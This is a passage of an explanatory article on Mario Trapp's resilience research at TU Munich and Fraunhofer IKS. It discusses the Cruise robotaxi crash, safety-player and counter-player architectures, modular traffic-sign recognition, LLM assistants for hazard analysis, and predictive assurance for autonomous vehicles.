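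The reply is convincing for this crash because engineers can foresee that a car might hit a person, even if they cannot foresee how. Cruise staff called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical", but they could have written a rule for collisions with people without imagining it. The fallback still depends on foresight, though at a more general level. Staying put is also dangerous on a railway crossing or in a burning tunnel. If engineers add exceptions for such places, the software must again diagnose its situation correctly to choose a safe reaction.

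The evolution loop would have had trouble with this crash too. A report in the car's own concepts would have described a side impact followed by a loss of traction, so engineers would have needed the raw recordings to find the mistake. The first video clips sent to the remote staff showed the collision but not the dragging. Cruise initially classed the crash as minor and kept the rest of its fleet on the road with the same gap in the software.

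### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Cruise's car was following a rule that people had written. Trapp wants people to remain responsible for such rules. On the Fraunhofer IKS blog he writes that "we reason about risk and define rules that the system will follow". Engineers have to conclude beforehand that a car following these rules is safe enough. In January 2023 he knew of no approach that let a machine make this judgement itself, and he thought that was good.

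His 2025 slides come closer to addressing unforeseen situations. They have headings such as "Risk Models @ Runtime" and describe applying the hazard analysis while the car is driving. In one slide, the running system arrives at a combination of controllability and severity that appears in neither row of the engineers' cruise control table.

Trapp can fairly answer that the software is still applying human rules, since engineers choose the inference method and ISO 26262 determines which level follows from the ratings. In the 2023 post he had already classed a method that evaluates exposure, controllability and severity at runtime as adapting safety requirements, not as reasoning about risk. By that standard the slides are consistent with his position. But engineers who used to judge each hazardous situation now approve a formula that rates situations they may never see. If the formula is wrong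 in some unusual mixture of city and highway, the car will act on the result before anyone has looked at it.

### Can machines learn new concepts?

Trapp's case for the emergency stop rests partly on his October 2022 prediction that learning new concepts "on a semantic level" would remain out of reach for cognitive systems for the foreseeable future. His restriction may still be needed even if machines acquire this ability.

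A driverless car would have to learn under severe constraints. The robotaxi had 0.78 seconds from the moment the pedestrian entered its lane, and it could not learn by trial and error because an error could injure or kill her.

Engineers can approve Trapp's adaptive systems because they know the permitted configurations and the concepts behind them before the machine goes into operation. They cannot check in advance a concept that the machine forms on the road, even if it learns quickly and well. Good average test results do not show whether the next concept will be right, and unless engineers can establish that, they have no grounds for letting the car act on it. Trapp's restriction could therefore still be justified if his prediction proves wrong, but the reason would then be that engineers cannot yet assure what the machine learns.

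In his 2025 slides, Trapp allows such learning outside the safety-critical part. He divides the machine into a "safety player", the last line of defence, and a "counter-player", which optimizes utility and tries to keep the safety player from having to intervene. The counter-player may use AI and cloud data that engineers could not approve for safety-critical decisions. It could slow down early after learning that camels tend to wander into the road, while the safety player still enforced the minimum distance.

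That division would help less after a collision, when the safety player itself has to detect whether moving is dangerous. A possible compromise is to let a learning system block a movement but never start one. An AI that recognised the legs in the robotaxi's camera image could then have stopped the pullover. Blocking too many movements would leave cars stranded, so this too would need testing.

### A constitution for machines

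The problem grows when many machines depend on one another. A single car that stops because it is unsure what to do is usually a nuisance, but a fleet that does so can block a street. Koopman reports that before the October crash, San Francisco's emergency responders had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work.

Trapp addresses such systems in a thought experiment called "constitutional safety assurance". He imagines many independent machines, connected to each other and to the cloud, working towards a common goal. No central computer is responsible for overall safety. People and machines work side by side and influence each other's behaviour, and misunderstandings are common. Trapp questions whether safety methods developed for a saw blade cover would work here, and suggests borrowing from the way societies govern themselves.

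The machines would operate under a safety constitution. Operators and policymakers would act as the legislature and write its rules. Some components of the network would serve as an executive, checking that machines comply and intervening when they do not. A judicial body could ban a machine or its manufacturer from the network, and rescue teams would repair damage and keep it from spreading.

Trapp suggests this as an idea to consider but doesn't work out how it would function. Like any other set of safety rules, the constitution would be written by people who cannot foresee everything the machines will do together. Its advantage is that the executive could intervene against a harmful pattern, such as a street full of stopped cars, even when every machine involved is obeying its own rules. Punishment would work differently than it does among people. The threat of a ban can make a manufacturer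 more careful, but a ban protects people from an unsafe machine only by removing the machine.

California already had the power to exclude a manufacturer in 2023. Its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise had met with the department the day after the crash but had not drawn attention to the dragging, which the department said it learned about later from another government agency. The case shows that a court for machines would need its own access to their recordings to use such a power.

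## How does the idea shape research at the TU Munich chair and Fraunhofer IKS?

Research at Trapp's university chair starts from his definition of resilience. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) describes two strands of work on its page about the chair. The first moves the last engineering steps from design time to runtime, so a machine can adapt its own requirements, architecture and behaviour. This is the self-adaptive approach Trapp describes in his blog posts.

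The second strand is about the engineers, who may have to assure the safety of hundreds of versions of a system in a year. Their models of the system become less accurate with each change, and updating them by hand costs more than companies can afford. The chair wants to build an "intelligent engineering companion", an AI that keeps the models current using code, test results and safety analyses. Its researchers doubt that the methods behind large language models will be enough, because engineering offers too little data for brute-force training and safety engineers need to follow every step. They therefore want the companion to work at a symbolic level, with explicit models.

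The first strand depends on the second. If engineers need six months to assure a new version that closes a gap in a car's models, cars already on the road with those models keep the gap in the meantime.

Trapp also teaches the subject in a summer lecture. According to TUM's *Engineering Resilient Cognitive Systems*, it covers resilience concepts, general safety methods, safety assurance for AI and adaptive safety architectures. The methods part concentrates on the "safety of the intended functionality", which deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. The course description is more ambitious than Trapp's own posts. It says the lecture will discuss how systems can optimize utility and guarantee safety in "every conceivable and unimaginable situation", whereas in the posts he expects only a safe reaction from a machine that lacks the necessary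 concepts.

### Three research areas, three kinds of intelligence

At Fraunhofer IKS, resilience is one of three research areas. Researchers in trustworthy AI develop methods that make AI safer and easier to understand. Those in safety assurance work out which requirements an AI must meet to be safe enough, and build safety cases, which are structured arguments that a whole system is safe. The third area, resilient software systems, covers machines that keep track of their surroundings and their own goals and adapt to both.

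Resilience links the research areas through the models that a machine uses while it runs. Fraunhofer IKS wants the assurance researchers' safety models to fit the models a machine uses to manage its own resilience. For example, a safety case may assume that a pedestrian detector works only in daylight. A car can use that assumption while running only if its software represents daylight and can check for it.

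In his September 2025 talk, Trapp arranged the research differently, under the heading "three-fold intelligence":

| Kind | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Autonomy through resilient AI | Recognising traffic signs through separate concepts |
| Adaptive | Continuous adaptation to the context and the system's own state | The safety player and counter-player |
| Cooperative | Humans and AI adapting the system together, before and during a mission | Measuring human attention with brain-computer interfaces |

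### Recognising a traffic sign piece by piece

An ordinary neural network labels a traffic sign without showing engineers how it reached that label. *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (Heidemann, 2024) divides the task among modules that each recognise one visual concept, then combines their outputs. Trapp used this method as an example in his talk. A 20 km/h sign is round, with a red border, a white background and the digits 2 and 0. A 120 km/h sign has the same features plus the digit 1.

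Engineers can count how many concepts separate two signs. Only one separates 20 from 120, so a single module that wrongly detects a 1 could make a car read 20 as 120. Engineers can find this weakness before testing and fix it by improving that module or adding a concept. The count also shows when the list of concepts is too short. If the modules detect only which digits are present, they cannot distinguish 10 from 100.

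For an important concept, engineers can use two detectors. Trapp's example is detecting the octagon of a stop sign with both a learned detector and a conventional image-processing algorithm. If the first misses 1% of octagons and the second 2%, and their errors are independent, only 0.02% of octagons are missed by both. In practice the errors will overlap, because mud on a sign obscures it for both.

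The modules can also give a partial answer. If they recognise a white triangle but not the symbol inside it, they report a warning sign with an unknown symbol, and the car can at least slow down. Trapp's camel example also relies on general concepts.

### The safety player and the counter-player

Safeguards often make a machine less useful. According to the science news service idw, this problem motivated LOPAAS, a joint project of Fraunhofer IKS, Fraunhofer IESE and the University of York. With the technology available at the time, a self-driving car that was safer than a human driver would have been slower and less comfortable.

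Fraunhofer IKS encountered the same conflict in a project for Hitachi that ended in March 2025. Its report, *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026), describes a simulated robot arm that had to move a workpiece without hitting a person who entered its workspace. The arm had learned its movements by trial and error, which doesn't guarantee safety, so the researchers added protective checks around the AI and ran 10,000 scenarios. Each check increased the share of scenarios that ended safely, and combining them all increased it further. But the checks also intervened in some scenarios that the AI would have completed safely alone. The institute considers the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

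Trapp divides a machine into a safety player and a counter-player to reduce such losses. In *Safety-Counter-Player* (Trapp, Herd and Frank, 2025), the safety player intervenes only when it must, which gives the counter-player more freedom to optimize utility. With AI, cloud data and messages from other vehicles, the counter-player can drive more like a person, who guesses what others intend and keeps an alternative ready in case the guess is wrong, and so doesn't always have to leave a worst-case gap.

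The safety player continuously reports an alertness value from 0 to 1, rather than only raising an alarm when a limit is reached. The counter-player can change its strategy as the value rises.

Trapp's braking example shows how much room there is for such changes. His slides give no speed, but 50 km/h (13.89 m/s) reproduces both distances:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b}: \qquad \frac{13.89^2}{2 \cdot 4} \approx 24.1 \text{ m}, \qquad \frac{13.89^2}{2 \cdot 10} \approx 9.6 \text{ m}$$

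Half a second of reaction time would add 6.9 m to both the comfortable stop and the near-limit one.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 15 m ahead, too close for a comfortable stop. If the counter-player gets no warning and brakes at 4 m/s², the car is still doing 40 km/h after 8.9 m, and the safety player has to make an emergency stop in the remaining 6.1 m. If a high alertness value prompts the counter-player to brake at 6.4 m/s² from the start, the car stops within the 15 m without the safety player intervening, and the passengers feel a hard stop rather than an emergency one.

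The design resembles the older Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches between an advanced controller, which may use machine learning, and a baseline controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) applies Simplex to a self-driving car. In one of its examples, the car has to stop at a set point on the hard shoulder. The module switches to the baseline controller if two more control cycles at full acceleration could leave the car unable to stop there with comfortable braking.

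Simplex therefore already lets unverified AI drive while a verified controller stands by. Trapp's design adds the graded warning and explicitly tasks the counter-player with avoiding interventions. A Simplex controller could do something similar if its developers programmed it to calculate how close it was to the switching point. Kobayashi and colleagues also mix comfort with safety, which Trapp criticises, by using comfortable braking in a safety condition. One benefit is that a car that plans for 4 m/s² has braking power in reserve if something goes wrong. In Trapp's design, engineers have to justify the 10 m/s² for the road the car is on.

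The counter-player affects safety even though it is outside the safety-critical path. Suppose the safety player fails once in 10,000 interventions. If the counter-player needs an intervention once in 1,000 hours, an intervention fails once in 10 million hours; if it needs one every ten hours, an intervention fails once in 100,000 hours. Trapp therefore wants the counter-player to be highly reliable and to follow basic safety principles, though he asks for "high-quality" instead of "religious" safety. If the safety case depends on a low intervention rate, engineers will need evidence for that rate too.

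The safety player also has to detect the pedestrian, and may need its own AI to do so. In the talk, Trapp presented a monitoring architecture called "dual intelligence" that could help. It pairs a learned person detector with a second system that looks for individual body parts, so legs alone could count as evidence of a person. Such a setup might have helped in the Cruise crash, where a camera showed the trapped woman's feet and lower legs.

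### An AI companion for safety engineers

Work on the engineering companion has produced several prototypes. Geissler, Roscher and Trapp (2024), in *Concept-Guided LLM Agents for Human-AI Safety Codesign*, began with an agent built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. When an engineer asks a question, the model identifies the task by repeatedly choosing among two to four predefined concepts. Conventional software then does the calculation, and the language model puts the result into words.

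They tried the agent on a simplified self-driving system. When asked what would happen if both radars and the motion sensor failed, it answered that the signal processor would fail too. It also named six components that could each bring down the whole system if they failed. It suggested duplicating one of them, the sensor fusion, which would help if one copy broke but not if both contained the same programming error.

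Geissler and colleagues report that the agent identified the task and used the right tools in all their examples, but they present a handful of examples and no error rate. In one answer, the language model's explanation would have misled an engineer who relied on it. The software had looked for the shortest path through the system, but according to the explanation, the components on this path "have the longest duration in terms of time".

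The next experiment tested whether access to documents helps a language model write safety requirements. In *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG*, Balu, Geissler and colleagues (2025) took 58 questions from a safety study of Apollo, an open-source driving platform. A typical question was what must not happen when rain impairs the camera's object detection. GPT-3.5 answered them without documents, with passages from a standard document search, and with summaries from agents that first chose the most relevant documents.

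On average, the answers from all three versions were about equally similar to the experts' requirements. The agents scored much higher for the relevance of the retrieved material, but this result is weaker than it looks. In the published rain example, one of the agents' summaries is word for word the same as the final answer, so the two were bound to agree. GPT-3.5 was also the judge. Balu and colleagues suspect that human experts would prefer the agents' more detailed answers, but they did not ask any.

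Trapp and Geissler presented the practical version, the Safety Companion, in their interview with Hengl, *We combine the strengths of GPT with those of established safety tools*. Engineers can talk to it as they would to a chatbot, while it searches company documents and runs established safety tools in the background. After a software update, it is meant to identify what the change affects and what new evidence the engineers need. A human remains responsible for judging whether the system is safe.

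Kreutz, Drabek and Beck make the commercial argument in *Mind the Economic Safety Gap*. The gap is the difference between the machines that companies can build and those that they can prove safe. A small manufacturer may be able to afford a robot that works at high speed without a fence, but not the custom safety analysis. Kreutz and colleagues built an assistant for hazard analysis and expect such tools to cut the time for safety assurance from months to weeks. By June 2026, Fraunhofer IKS was promising larger savings, saying in *Do you trust your AI agent?* that a hazard analysis could take hours instead of weeks, depending on complexity.

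Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* evaluates a tool in which engineers review the system description and requirements before the language model suggests any hazards. On a limited manufacturing example, the tool produced better and more clearly structured hazards than an off-the-shelf language model and took less expert effort than traditional workshops. But its list was less complete than one from experts alone.

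Completeness matters more than speed here, because engineers will not write a safety goal for a hazard that is missing from the list. The tool is therefore safer as a second opinion than as a replacement for the workshop. In a demonstrator that the institute took to a trade fair in June 2026, visitors first mark the hazards they see in a production scene and then compare their list with the AI's.

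All these tools rely on a person to catch mistakes, and that person may stop paying attention. Trapp doubts that surveys can measure this, since few people would admit to clicking "approved" without reading. His group's ongoing work on cooperative intelligence therefore aims to measure workload and attention directly with brain-computer interfaces. If reviewers turn out to approve long AI-written lists with little attention, the tools will have saved time but reduced safety.

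### Collecting evidence before the next release

Some of the safety evidence for a new software version has to come from the road. Trapp's slides give an automotive cycle time of 10 to 14 days, which leaves little time to collect that evidence after the software is finished. In his approach, "predictive assurance", engineers draft the safety argument for a future release, identify the missing evidence, and use the current release to gather it. A data collector, which Trapp calls an "evidence oracle", runs in shadow mode.

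If a component runs in shadow mode for 3 million km without making a particular error, engineers can be 95% confident that the error occurs less than once per million km, provided that conditions stay the same. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 40 km a day would cover that distance in about eight days, which is within Trapp's cycle. To show that an error occurs less than once per 100 million km, the same fleet would need about two years. Predictive assurance therefore works better for fairly common errors, such as braking for no reason, than for rare fatal ones. If the engineers change the component in the meantime, they have to show that the earlier kilometres are still valid evidence.

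### How much of the research is about resilience?

Resilience sets the direction of the chair's research. It is in the chair's name, it defines the first strand, and the second strand supports it.

The idea plays a smaller role at Fraunhofer IKS. The institute's motto is "Safe Intelligence", and it describes resilience as an important element of that. Its *Engineering AI for safe systems* lists five fields of work: automation, health, mobility, quantum computing and defence. The institute's magazine reflects this range. Of 23 articles from July 2025 to November 2026 that the institute lists by topic, four are about quantum computing and four about medicine, including one on finding facial fractures in medical images. None of the titles or summaries contains the word "resilience", although one mentions adaptive production. The list is a rough guide to the institute's research, because it shows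 only a few recent articles per topic and the magazine also aims to attract clients.

Generative AI has a more prominent place. It was the main focus of the institute's annual event (Fraunhofer IKS, *Safe Intelligence Day 2026*), and the institute also advertised it, along with AI agents, for the SPS automation fair that November (Fraunhofer IKS, 2026). Fraunhofer IKS's *Digital Signal Processing Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (DSgenAI)* describes a €30 million project on generative AI for signal processing, in which the institute is a partner and studies how to integrate the technology safely into critical workflows.

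Funding probably explains part of this breadth. The institute belongs to the Fraunhofer society, which gets most of its income from contract research, so Fraunhofer institutes need to work on what companies and public funders will pay for. Bavaria's economics ministry funded the counter-player paper and much of the work on language models.

Trapp can include more of the research in his concept because he uses the word "resilient" broadly. In his talk, he counts the traffic sign method as "Resilient AI", although it makes recognition easier to check and does not adapt to anything at runtime. The counter-player and the runtime hazard analysis fit his own definition of resilience much better. The engineering assistants are indirectly connected to the concept, because a machine that keeps encountering new situations needs engineers who can reassess its safety quickly. Quantum computing and the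 fracture images have no such connection, and the institute presents them as separate fields.
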